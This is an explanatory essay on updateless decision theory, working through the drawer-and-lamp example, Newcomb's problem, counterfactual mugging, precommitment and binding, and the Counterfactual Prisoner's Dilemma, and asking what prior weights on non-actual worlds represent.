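# Updateless decision theory and cooperation with agents in non-actual or logically impossible worlds

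## Background: worlds, priors and policies

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that differs from older theories over which beliefs an agent should use to judge its options. An ordinary agent revises its beliefs after observing something, then picks the act that looks best. An updateless agent follows the rule for acting that looked best by the beliefs it held before it observed anything, whatever it has since seen. The two agents do the same thing in most situations, but they can act differently when somebody else can foresee how the agent would act. The updateless agent will then sometimes give something up for the sake of agents, or of itself, in a world that it knows did not come about. Not everyone accepts that this is rational, and those who accept it disagree about whether an agent should make the same kind of sacrifice for "worlds" in which some truth of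 mathematics is false.

### Expected utility, worlds and updating

Decision theorists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an option is the average of these numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability given that option. An even chance of $60 or nothing has an expected utility of 30 for an agent that values every dollar equally, as the agents in the money examples below do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the usual advice, which is to take an option with the highest expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* that almost all decision theories share this foundation. They disagree about how to calculate the probability of an outcome given an action.

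A possible world is a complete way things could be, although in examples a short list of the relevant facts will do. The prior is the set of weights, adding up to 1, that an agent gives to the possible worlds before it takes in any observation. Suppose that someone has put $60 in either the left or the right drawer of a cabinet, that the agent may open one drawer, and that a lamp on top shines red or blue. The lamp is a useful but fallible guide to where the money is. There are four worlds to consider:

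| World | Prior weight | Weight after red | Weight after blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money left, lamp red | 0.5 | 5/6 | 0 |
| Money left, lamp blue | 0.1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Money right, lamp red | 0.1 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Money right, lamp blue | 0.3 | 0 | 3/4 |

After seeing red, the agent updates by dropping the two blue worlds and dividing the remaining weights, 0.5 and 0.1, by their sum, so that they again add up to 1. The left drawer is now worth 5/6 of $60, or $50, and the right drawer is worth $10. If the lamp had shone blue, the left drawer would have been worth $15 and the right $45. Once the agent has seen red, the blue worlds are non-actual worlds, which are possible worlds that the agent knows did not come about.

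### From acts to policies

The agent could also have chosen a policy before the lamp came on. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. With two colours and two drawers, there are four policies. "Always left" leads to the money in worlds with a combined weight of 0.6, so it is worth $36. "Always right" is worth $24. "Left on red, right on blue" leads to the money in worlds with a combined weight of 0.8, so it is worth $48. The reverse policy is worth $12.

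The best policy prescribes the same acts that the updating agent chose, because the payoff in each world depends only on what the agent does after the colour it sees in that world. The sum over worlds therefore splits into a red part and a blue part, which the agent can maximise separately. The red part is the updated expected utility multiplied by 0.6, the prior probability of red. Multiplying every option's expected utility by the same positive number does not change which option is best.

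This argument fails if something in the red worlds responds to what the agent *would* do on seeing blue. One example is a predictor, often called Omega, which works out what an agent would do and acts on the answer. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, illustrates the difference with game trees. An ordinary tree has points where the player moves and points where chance moves. As long as the player never forgets anything, updating and reasoning backwards from the end of such a game gives the right answer. AlephNeil then adds points, imagined as "telepathic robots", where the path depends on the player's strategy for some state of information, whether or not the player has carried it out yet. In games with these robots, the best act after updating can differ from the act that the best policy prescribes.

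UDT sides with the policy. Its rule is to choose the policy π for which this sum is largest:

**EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π), added up over all worlds w**

EU(π) is the expected utility of the policy π. P(w) is the weight of world w in the prior, and U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in w if the agent's policy is π. The description of w has to leave open what the agent does and whatever depends on that, since otherwise the policy could make no difference. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility, observes x, and performs the act that the policy assigns to x. It does not change the weights P(w) after observing x, even for worlds that x rules out.

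### Newcomb's problem

The standard example with a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box A holds $1,000, and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in B if she expected the agent to take only B, and has left B empty if she did not.

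Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how good the news of it would be. Box B is full with probability 0.99 given that the agent takes only B, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. B is full with probability 0.01 given that the agent takes both boxes, so two-boxing is worth $11,000. Evidential decision theorists therefore conclude that the agent should take only B.

Causal decision theorists count only what the act would bring about. The predictor has already either filled B or left it empty, so B is full with some probability p that the agent can no longer influence. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. On this view the agent should therefore take both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so the agent will usually find B empty.

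An updateless agent starts from two worlds, one in which the predictor is right (weight 0.99) and one in which she errs (0.01). Under a one-boxing policy, these worlds pay $1,000,000 and nothing. Under a two-boxing policy, they pay $1,000 and $1,001,000. The weighted totals are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as the evidential figures, but the updateless agent treats the prediction as depending on its policy, while the evidential agent relies on a correlation.

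Yudkowsky and Soares explain this dependence by comparing agent and predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and both add 6288 to 1048, both will show 7336, though neither acts on the other. A good predictor has in effect a second calculator, a model of the agent's way of deciding. Mere correlation is different, as their smoking lesion problem is meant to show. In this imaginary case smoking does not cause cancer; a lesion causes both the cancer and a love of smoking. An agent who enjoys smoking would, on the simplest evidential theory, abstain in order to avoid the bad news. The lesion contains no model of anyone's decision, however, so abstaining gains nothing, and on this point Yudkowsky and Soares side with the causal theorists. (More elaborate evidential theories also allow smoking.)

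Updateless and evidential agents act differently when box B is also transparent. In this variant, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the predictor fills B if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*. When B is full, causal and evidential agents update on seeing the million, compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and take both boxes. The updateless agent compares policies. Taking only B when B is full, and both boxes when B is empty, has an expected gain of $990,010, while taking both boxes in either case has an expected gain of $11,000. The updateless agent therefore takes only B, even when it can see that both boxes are full.

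Many people find that absurd, yet have the opposite reaction to Parfit's hitchhiker, which has the same structure. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she judges that he will pay her when they arrive. AlephNeil sets the utilities at 0 for staying in the desert, 10 for reaching the city and 9 for reaching it and paying. Once the traveller has arrived, he gets 10 if he doesn't pay and 9 if he does. But if the driver never misjudges, a policy of paying gets him 9, while a policy of not paying gets him 0 because she leaves him in the desert.

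### Where the theory came from

UDT began with Wei Dai's (2009) LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, in which he set out to combine ideas already under discussion on the forum with some of his own. AlephNeil credits the theory to Dai and another contributor, Vladimir Nesov. Dai asked readers to imagine being a decision algorithm S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. The universe is a larger program that runs S somewhere inside it. Choosing Y determines what S returns to every program that calls it with input X, as well as the output of any program logically equivalent to S, such as a predictor's accurate model of it.

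Dai's agent does not need to update at any step of this procedure. Some of the programs it cares about may neither call S with input X nor depend on S's answer in any other way. These programs contribute the same amount for every output Y, so the agent can leave them out of the comparison without setting their probability to zero and rescaling the others.

This first version, now called UDT1, still chose an act for one input at a time. In 2010 Dai found a case where it fails. Omega copies an agent and tells each copy its number, 1 or 2. Each must pick A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Copy 1 considers what its choosing A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and the copies always match. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then A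 and B look equally good, so copy 1 may as well choose A, but copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A. Either way they get nothing. Dai's remedy, UDT1.1, has the agent choose the whole policy first and look at its own number afterwards. "A for number 1, B for number 2" is one of the two best policies. Both copies run the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, so they choose the same policy and each gets $10.

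McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), where f is a policy and E is a list of histories, one for each program the agent cares about. U(E) is the utility of those histories taken together, and M(f, E) is the probability that they would occur if the agent followed f. The formula given earlier is the special case in which the agent values each world independently of the others and knows how each would go under any policy.

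Functional decision theory (FDT) is closely related to UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares, who developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, name Dai among their forerunners. They hold that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best result, counting the effects on everything that depends on that function. Their main formula selects an act for the observation at hand, as UDT1 does, but they say in a footnote that they prefer a version that ranges over policies. In that form FDT and UDT1.1 are very nearly the same theory. They differ mostly in how the agent learns what would follow from a given output. Dai leaves this to a "mathematical intuition" that he does not specify, while Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a diagram of what depends on what is available and admit that nobody yet knows how to construct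 one in general. The function has only one output for a given input, so imagining another means imagining a mathematical falsehood. This connects FDT to the unsolved problem of logical uncertainty.

Academic philosophers have been slow to accept FDT. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He argues that an agent who can see a million dollars in the box gets more by taking both boxes, and that what the box would have held under some other supposition is irrelevant to the agent's present choice. He grants that agents who follow FDT may meet full boxes more often, and that this should matter to an engineer deciding what sort of agent to build. But an engineer in a world that punished FDT agents would build a different sort. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to one form of this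 complaint that Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes the agent takes, not to the theory by which it decides.

Schwarz also offers a case in which no one deliberately rewards or punishes the agent. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had advised against children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even in misery. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he lives a worse life than a causal decision theorist would. The objection is strongest against agents that give weight to worlds in which they were never born, as an updateless agent does when it doesn't update on its own existence. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict on such cases from neutral premises. That seems right, since the two sides can agree on every payoff and still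 disagree about whether to evaluate the policy or the act in the agent's current situation.

### Updateless agents still use what they observe

Despite the name, an updateless agent does learn from what it observes. In front of the cabinet, it opens the left drawer if the lamp is red and the right drawer if it is blue, as any other agent would. This policy is worth $48, while one that ignored the lamp would be worth at most $36. The agent has already used its prior to choose what to do for each color, and it uses the observation to determine which of those choices to carry out. For such an agent, learning something means responding to it as its earlier self would have wanted.

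Dai made the same point in his original post with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball will be red, and its score rises with the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The policy with the best average score is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball is drawn and 3/8 after two red balls. Ordinary updating gives the same probabilities, but the agent reaches them without updating.

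An updating agent may have reason to avoid information. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold before the transparent version of Newcomb's problem begins, because she knows that she will take both boxes if she sees the million, and that the predictor knows this too. An updateless agent with an accurate prior doesn't need the blindfold, because it can look into the box and still leave the $1,000 behind.

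The misreading is partly right. When letting an act depend on an observation would lose more in other worlds than it would gain in this one, weighted by the prior, the agent acts as if it had not made the observation. With the transparent boxes, it still gets the million in this world. In counterfactual mugging, it pays in one world, and the reward for being an agent that pays comes only in another.

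## Counterfactual mugging: paying for a world that did not happen

Counterfactual mugging takes its name from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), in which Omega walks up to an agent and announces that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, and for that reason Omega is asking for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Omega is honest, and the agent knows this. Nothing else depends on the agent's answer. (The idea is a little older than the name. A comment under Nesov's post mentions a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran of much the same case, which an academic named Korff had devised.)

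The agent has two policies to compare:

| Policy | Heads (weight 0.5) | Tails (weight 0.5) | Expected gain by the prior | Expected gain after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the prior, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. For an agent that has updated on tails, paying just loses $100. The two calculations can lead to different choices even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, a policy of paying is worth $5,000 × q − $50 under the prior and a policy of refusing is worth $5,000 × (1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above 0.505.

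Causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse to pay, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. The evidential theorist refuses even though she takes every correlation into account, because she is already certain that the coin landed tails and that she won't get the $10,000, and no correlation between her act and Omega's prediction can change that. An agent that follows UDT pays.

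Nesov adds two conditions to keep the problem from having an easy answer. The offer comes only once, so the agent cannot pay now in the hope of collecting later. He also assumes that, under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the coin would land tails in almost all branches. Otherwise an agent might pay because it cared about copies of itself that were receiving $10,000 in other branches.

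### The precommitment argument

Suppose first that the agent had heard about the offer before the toss. As Nesov suggests, it could then have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it refused Omega's request for the $100. On tails, paying would cost $100 and refusing would cost $1,000, so even an agent that updates would pay. Omega would foresee this, so the contract would raise the agent's expected gain from $0 to $4,950.

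In Nesov's story there is no contract, because the agent learns of the game only when the coin has already landed. To get from the contract to the conclusion that the agent should pay anyway, a defender of paying needs roughly this argument:

1. An agent that knew of the offer before the toss would want to bind itself to pay.
2. Rational agents should not need a contract, or any other outside device, to do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do.
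3. It makes no difference that this particular agent never considered the offer in advance.
4. So the agent should pay.

Few people dispute that an agent should bind itself to pay if it gets the chance, but even this depends on what else the agent thinks it might meet. One reader of Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega, who then tosses the coin, with probability 1 − p. With Nesov's sums, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33, so if the two beings were equally likely, the agent would want to bind itself to refuse.

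Nesov replied that the agent commits to pay only in exactly the situation he describes. This does not answer the objection about No-mega, who rewards people who would refuse to pay in exactly that situation. Another reader gave a better answer, that it is as easy to imagine a being who gives $10,000 to people who would *pay* Omega. If the prior gives these two beings the same weight, their rewards cancel and only Omega's own offer is left. An agent therefore has reason to bind itself to pay only if, under its prior, the rewards for refusing do not outweigh the rewards for paying. Nesov's problem suggests such a prior without quite stating it.

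### Sophisticated agents and the need for binding

The claim that rational agents should not need binding is more controversial. Philosophers who study sequences of decisions distinguish three ways of dealing with a plan that one will later want to abandon. A naive agent adopts whatever plan looks best and drops it when something else looks better. A sophisticated agent works backwards, predicting what it will choose at each later point, and adopts only plans that it expects to keep. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out, even where it would choose differently if it were starting afresh. If all three hear of Omega's offer before the toss and have no means of binding themselves, they fare as follows:

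| Agent | Plan before the toss | Act after tails | Expected gain before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pay | Refuse | $0 |
| Sophisticated | Refuse | Refuse | $0 |
| Resolute | Pay | Pay | $4,950 |

Defenders of paying sometimes accuse refusers of inconsistency for wanting one thing before the toss and another after it. This accusation fits the naive agent, which plans to pay and then refuses. But the sophisticated agent never makes a plan it later breaks. It knows that it will refuse on tails, treats this as a fact about its circumstances, and expects nothing from Omega.

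Foresight does cost the sophisticated agent money. Before the toss, it would give up to $4,950 for Nesov's contract. If a lawyer charged $4,900 to draw it up, the agent would sign and have an expected gain of $50, while a resolute agent would get the full $4,950 without a lawyer. Philosophers have argued in other cases over whether such a loss shows a defect in the sophisticated agent's reasoning or is just bad luck.

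In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne took the view that it is bad luck. One of their examples is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first half the apple and each later one half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Accepting any given piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, because one piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. So she accepts them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by accepting none. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and avoid the loss. They conclude that rational agents who cannot bind themselves can be exploited in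 some situations, and that they are no less rational for it.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) turns this into a general principle in order to argue against it. According to the Binding Principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. A sophisticated refuser could use the principle to excuse the loss of $4,950, although Meacham does not discuss counterfactual mugging.

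Meacham objects that a problem in which the agent can bind herself is a different problem. He compares the principle with a defence of causal decision theory in a case called Death in Damascus. A man must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death, an excellent predictor, is waiting in whichever city she expects him to choose. Under causal decision theory, any reason he has to think he will go to one city is a reason to go to the other, so he can never settle on either. Some defenders answer that the problem goes away if he can pick a city with a randomising device that Death cannot predict. Meacham replies that a man with such a device has an even chance of survival, which puts him in a much better position than the original man, so his case doesn't show that the theory handles the original one well. In the same way, the claim that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself is about a different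 situation from the one she is in.

Meacham accepts a weaker principle. If no theory at all could avoid a bad result without binding, then the result would count against none of them. But he thinks that some theories can avoid it, and he constructs one, which he calls cohesive decision theory. The agent ranks its strategies by the sum

**CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ), added up over all worlds wᵢ**

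Here CS is a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. The function ic gives the agent's initial probability for world wᵢ, supposing it follows CS, and iu gives its initial utility for that world. The agent then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its present problem, which is in effect the act it would have bound itself to perform if it had been able to.

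The formula is very close to UDT's. It differs mainly in leaving open whether to evaluate the supposition that the agent follows a strategy evidentially or causally. On the evidential reading, an agent whose initial probabilities match Nesov's fair coin pays Omega, because a strategy that includes paying is worth $4,950 more than an otherwise identical one that doesn't.

Meacham's case against the Binding Principle is persuasive, but it applies less strongly to counterfactual mugging than to Satan's Apple. Eve is certain to end up worse off in the actual world than if she had refused everything, whereas the person who refuses Omega after tails ends up $100 better off in the actual world than the person who pays. Refusing is a loss only on average over both outcomes of the coin, and whether the agent should still average over both after seeing tails is the point in dispute. Meacham claims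 only that such losses are demerits, to be weighed with others, and he concedes that cohesive decision theory has odd results of its own. Under that theory, an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar should go there, because going and not drinking is the best strategy available, even though she expects to start drinking if she goes.

### An agent that never made a plan

Resolute choice does not support paying in Nesov's case, though it might appear to, because it requires an agent to keep to a plan, and Nesov's agent had no plan before Omega appeared and said the coin had landed. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), and David Gauthier argued for a related view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). Meacham notes that his cohesive rule differs from theirs on this point, because it does not require willpower, foresight or an earlier commitment.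 UDT does not require them either, since its followers can ask what the best policy would have been even if the question has only just occurred to them.

Gauthier's view poses another problem for the case for paying. He came to hold that an agent should carry out a plan only if this still leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker passes this test, since paying for the ride is better than dying in the desert. The agent that pays Omega after tails fails it, because it would have had $100 more if it had never been disposed to pay. One can therefore accept that rational agents keep their plans in many cases and still deny that they should pay Omega.

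Critics of paying point to the same asymmetry. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts as though it had committed itself to taking one box usually finds a million dollars there. But in counterfactual mugging, an agent that made no commitment to pay can refuse and keep its $100. The critics ask why it should be held to a promise that it would have made but didn't.

One of Nesov's readers argued for paying by describing the other outcome of the coin toss. Omega apologises and explains that it would have given you $10,000, but it simulated what you would do if it asked for $100, and you refused. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. The reader argued that, since both outcomes were equally likely, you should want to be that sort of person, which requires actually paying when asked. Another reader objected that the outcomes are no longer equally likely once Omega has said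 how the coin landed.

Neither the defender of paying nor the refuser can win this argument without assuming what the other denies. The defender can say that payers do better on average, but that average includes the heads world, which the refuser no longer counts. If the refuser replies that an agent should go by what it believes now, he assumes that the rational act is the one with the highest expected utility by the agent's current beliefs. Meacham makes this second point in response to the objection that cohesive decision theory relies on out-of-date probabilities. An agent that follows his theory agrees that the coin landed tails but doesn't accept that this settles what it should do.

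Intuitions about examples do not help much either, because most realistic examples bring back the features that Nesov excluded. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, Yudkowsky has argued that most people say yes when they imagine an Omega who often makes such offers. But in that setting almost everyone has an ordinary reason to pay. If paying today leads Omega to expect payment tomorrow, $100 buys an expected gain of $4,950 in the next round alone. Even a causal decision theorist should take that deal, so we cannot infer from people's answer what they think about the single offer.

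One reader tried to devise a realistic single offer, but the example has the same weakness. A company sells $100 lottery tickets with a prize of $10,000. Only two tickets remain, and one of them must win. You are out when the salesman calls, so your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf, and it loses. Bob asks for his $100 back. Most people would probably pay him, and the ticket was worth $5,000 in expectation when he bought it. But Bob will still be your neighbour, and you may want him to do you such favours again. The example also omits the condition that makes Omega's offer peculiar, which here would be that Bob would have kept the winnings if he had thought you wouldn't repay him for a losing ticket.

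### Does the theory recommend itself?

One can criticise refusing to pay without first calling the payment rational. In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms observed that choosing a decision method is itself a decision problem, so one can use a method to decide whether to adopt it. Richard Pettigrew (2023) calls a decision theory self-recommending if, when it is applied to the choice of decision theory, the permissible options include the theory itself.

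Nobody should expect a theory to pass this test under all conditions. Meacham gives the example of someone who knows that a coin landed heads and that she will forget this before she can bet on it. She would do better to adopt the rule "always bet on heads" than to maximise expected utility with her later, poorer information, but this is no criticism of maximising expected utility. Someone who now cares about the happiness of others but expects to care only about money in future has a similar reason to distrust her later choices. So Meacham confines the test to agents who expect to update correctly, keep the same goals and follow their theory.

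Evidential decision theorists fail even this restricted test when they face two transparent boxes, because before they see the contents they would rather be agents who always take only the box that may hold the million. Causal decision theorists fail it in Satan's Apple. Both fail it in counterfactual mugging, if they can judge strategies before the toss and before Omega makes its prediction. They value a strategy of paying at $4,950 and a strategy of refusing at $0, yet they know that they will refuse after tails. The usual excuses don't apply, because after tails they have forgotten nothing, their goals are the same, and their belief about the coin is true.

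The sophisticated agent chooses a plan by predicting how it will choose later. It predicts that it will refuse to pay Omega, so it plans to refuse, and its plan matches its later choice. It would still prefer to be following a rule that pays when Omega asks for the money.

An updateless agent passes the test, but this is unsurprising because the test scores a theory by its prospects before the observation, which is also how the agent scores its policies. Once the coin has landed, an updating agent can run the test again with its new beliefs. It finds that refusing is worth $100 more than paying, and so endorses itself as firmly as the updateless agent does. Self-recommendation is a good argument for someone deciding now how to treat later offers, since that person is still in the position before the toss. It is a much weaker argument for someone who has never thought about the matter and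 is looking at a coin that shows tails.

### The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

It would be a stronger argument if refusers lost money in the actual world, whichever way the coin fell. The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma is an attempt to construct such a case. According to *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author and another LessWrong contributor, Cousin_it, came up with the original version independently. Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent how it landed and asks for $100 in either case. It then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the *other* way. The four policies give these results:

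| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected gain by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that always pays gets $9,900 however the coin lands, and one that never pays gets nothing. An agent that has seen heads would prefer the policy "pay on tails only", which gives $10,000 in that world. But if it refuses on heads because only the heads world matters to it now, it would also refuse on tails because only the tails world would matter to it then, so its policy is never to pay.

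In this case, an agent that ignores the worlds its observations have ruled out does lose something in the actual world, because the amount it receives there depends on what it would have done in the other world. This counts against the principle that ignoring such worlds loses an agent nothing in the actual one, which many people who refuse to pay in the original case rely on.

The newer version of the dilemma makes the lesson starker. Omega predicts what the agent would do if the coin had landed the other way and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains the whole arrangement and asks for $1. If the envelope turns out to contain a prediction of refusal, Omega inflicts $1,000,000 worth of damage. People who always pay lose a dollar, and people who never pay lose a million. One reader said that he would refuse, because the punishment could fall only on a version of himself who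 did not exist. Another pointed out the mistake. By his own account the first reader would also have refused on the other side of the coin, so the prediction in the envelope would be "refuse" and the damage would be real. (A further objection was that paying to avoid damage gives in to extortion, whereas paying for a reward does not. The original version, in which Omega only hands out money, avoids that complication.)

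It does not follow that one should pay in counterfactual mugging. An agent can have reason to pay in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma even if it cares only about the actual world. If it has seen heads and thinks it would probably make the same choice on tails, then paying is good evidence that Omega predicted payment on tails and will therefore give it $10,000. An evidential decision theorist will pay if she thinks the probability that her two choices match is above 50.5 per cent, even though she has updated on heads and does not care about the tails world. Her reasoning is the same as in Newcomb's problem. This reasoning gives her no reason to pay in the original counterfactual mugging, because Omega hands over nothing after tails, whatever it predicted.

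The dilemma is also unlikely to move a committed causal decision theorist. Once the coin has landed, her choice cannot affect Omega's prediction, so she keeps her $100 and expects nothing more. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls FDT's advice "insane" in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a Twin, where an agent gives up a sure gain because an exact copy of itself is making the same choice. He would presumably feel the same about paying here. Causal decision theorists hold that payers end up richer because Omega rewards a disposition, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem, and that this does not make the payment rational.

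One could try to block the evidential theorist's way out by making Omega's two requests less alike. If Omega asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, an agent that would pay the smaller sum cannot automatically infer that it would pay the larger one. With $10,000 at stake, though, the difference hardly matters, and most agents would still expect to make the same choice in both cases. If the requests were so different that an agent's response to one was no evidence about its response to the other, evidential theorists would refuse either request and get nothing, while an updateless agent would pay either one and gain money whichever way the coin landed. Such a case would count against updating, and not only against causal decision theory.

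In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, however, an agent that pays is repaid in the same world. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays after seeing tails ends up $100 poorer than one that refuses, and no variation on the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma changes that. To pay, the agent must still give some weight to the world in which the coin landed heads.

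## What the weight on a non-actual world measures

An updateless agent that has seen the coin land tails still weights the heads world's payoffs by 0.5, even though it does not doubt the result. Suppose a stranger now offers it a $1 ticket that pays $10 if the coin landed heads. A policy of buying after tails loses $1 in the tails world and gains nothing in the heads world, where the agent never buys the ticket. So the agent declines, just as anyone who knew the result would. The 0.5 weight affects the agent's choice only when something in the heads world depends on what the agent does after tails, as Omega's gift does.

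In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Wei Dai asked what such weights mean. They might be beliefs about which possible world is real or, if all of them are real, about which one the agent is in. They might instead measure how real each world is, or how much the agent cares about it. An agent that has seen tails no longer believes that heads is as likely as tails, so anyone who defends paying and takes the weights to be beliefs must mean the beliefs the agent held before seeing the coin.

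### Honouring an earlier belief

This reading suits an agent that existed before the coin toss. At that time, the agent thought heads and tails were equally likely and would have bound itself to pay if it could. It now does what its earlier self would have wanted, and it need not suppose that the heads world exists anywhere.

But the present self knows something the earlier self did not, so it is not obvious why the present self should defer to the earlier one.

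It is also unclear whose belief the agent should act on. Benya Fallenstein, another LessWrong contributor, imagined a version in which the toss happened a million years ago and Omega would have made the sky green on heads. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody could ever have gained by committing to pay. In 2010 Fallenstein concluded that nobody should pay in this case. An updating agent that rewrites its own decision procedure would agree, because it would keep the beliefs it had when it did the rewriting. This point comes up in the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). If the agent rewrote itself today, it would pay Omega for tomorrow's toss but not for the ancient one.

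By 2014, Fallenstein had changed position and argued against updating on one's own existence. If the sky had been green, people who grew up under a blue sky would never have existed, but Omega could still have worked out what they would do and acted on the answer. These possible people would reason exactly as we do, including the step "I am conscious, so I exist", so we cannot adopt a rule of reasoning that only people who exist will follow. This argument does not rely on anyone's earlier beliefs.

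UDT in its usual form uses the weights that the agent gives to worlds before it observes anything. Dai points out that these should express total ignorance, and that no set of weights seems to do so. One popular candidate is the universal prior, which weights a world by the probability that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, outputs a description of it when fed random bits. The random bits spell out a particular n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program adds 1/1,024 to the weight of the world it describes, while a 20-bit program adds only about a millionth. But a program that is short on one universal machine may be long on another, so choosing a machine already puts some information into the prior.

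Dai considers the reply that evolution gave us a useful prior. He answers that, to the extent that we can trust this prior, evolution must have worked roughly like updating, which would have needed a prior too.

### Worlds that are more or less real

If every possible world exists, paying Omega looks like giving up $100 so that a real person very like oneself, in the heads world, can have $10,000. The heads world has to be a separate universe rather than a quantum branch of ours, because Nesov stipulated that the coin lands tails in nearly all branches. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed something similar in his mathematical universe hypothesis, according to which every mathematical structure is as real as the one we live in.

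Those who hold that everything exists need not explain why one possible world rather than another is real, or why we are lucky enough to be alive when most possible worlds are lifeless. Dai lists both among the difficulties of believing in a single real world. But they still need weights, and the weights cannot all be equal if there are infinitely many separate worlds to count. If each world gets the same positive number, the total is infinite, and if each gets zero, the total is zero. One of Dai's readers suggested using calculus to spread a total of 1 evenly over the worlds, as one can over the numbers between 0 and 1. Others replied that whether the spread is even depends on how one matches worlds to numbers.

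So some worlds must have more of what LessWrong writers call "measure" or "reality fluid" than others, and it is hard to say why those worlds have more. According to *Why does physics exist*, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Alexander Vilenkin have noted that nobody knows how to distribute measure among all possible universes. Any particular answer would also spoil the simplicity of saying that everything exists, because one could ask why that measure is the right one.

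In *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, Nevin Climenhaga objects that Tegmark's theory predicts that most observers are Boltzmann brains, which are minds that form by chance out of disordered matter. A defender can reply that these minds have very little measure, but would have to argue for this without observational evidence, since a person's experiences within a world are the same however real that world is.

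An agent who is convinced that the heads world exists may still refuse to pay. That world's existence gives the agent a reason to pay only if the agent cares about what happens there. Similarly, we all keep money that would do more good for strangers, even though we know the strangers exist.

### Weights as concern

Dai leans towards the view that the weights measure how much the agent cares about each world. This is possible because a probability affects a decision only when multiplied by a utility. If an agent halves a world's weight and doubles all the utilities in it, it will rank every policy as before. (The weights will no longer add up to 1, but the ranking does not require that.) We therefore cannot tell from its choices how much of the product is belief and how much is concern.

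An agent with caring weights can pay Omega without deferring to an outdated belief. When it sees tails, it learns which world it is in, but it can keep caring about the other, just as someone who learns which of two towns she lives in can keep caring about the other town. One of Dai's readers asked what belief consists of on this view, since an altruist who still cares about the heads worlds is nonetheless almost certain that the coin landed tails. The reader suggested that probabilities also reflect how much the agent can influence a world. The $1 ticket supports this, because the agent declines it for the reason that buying it would help nobody in the heads world.

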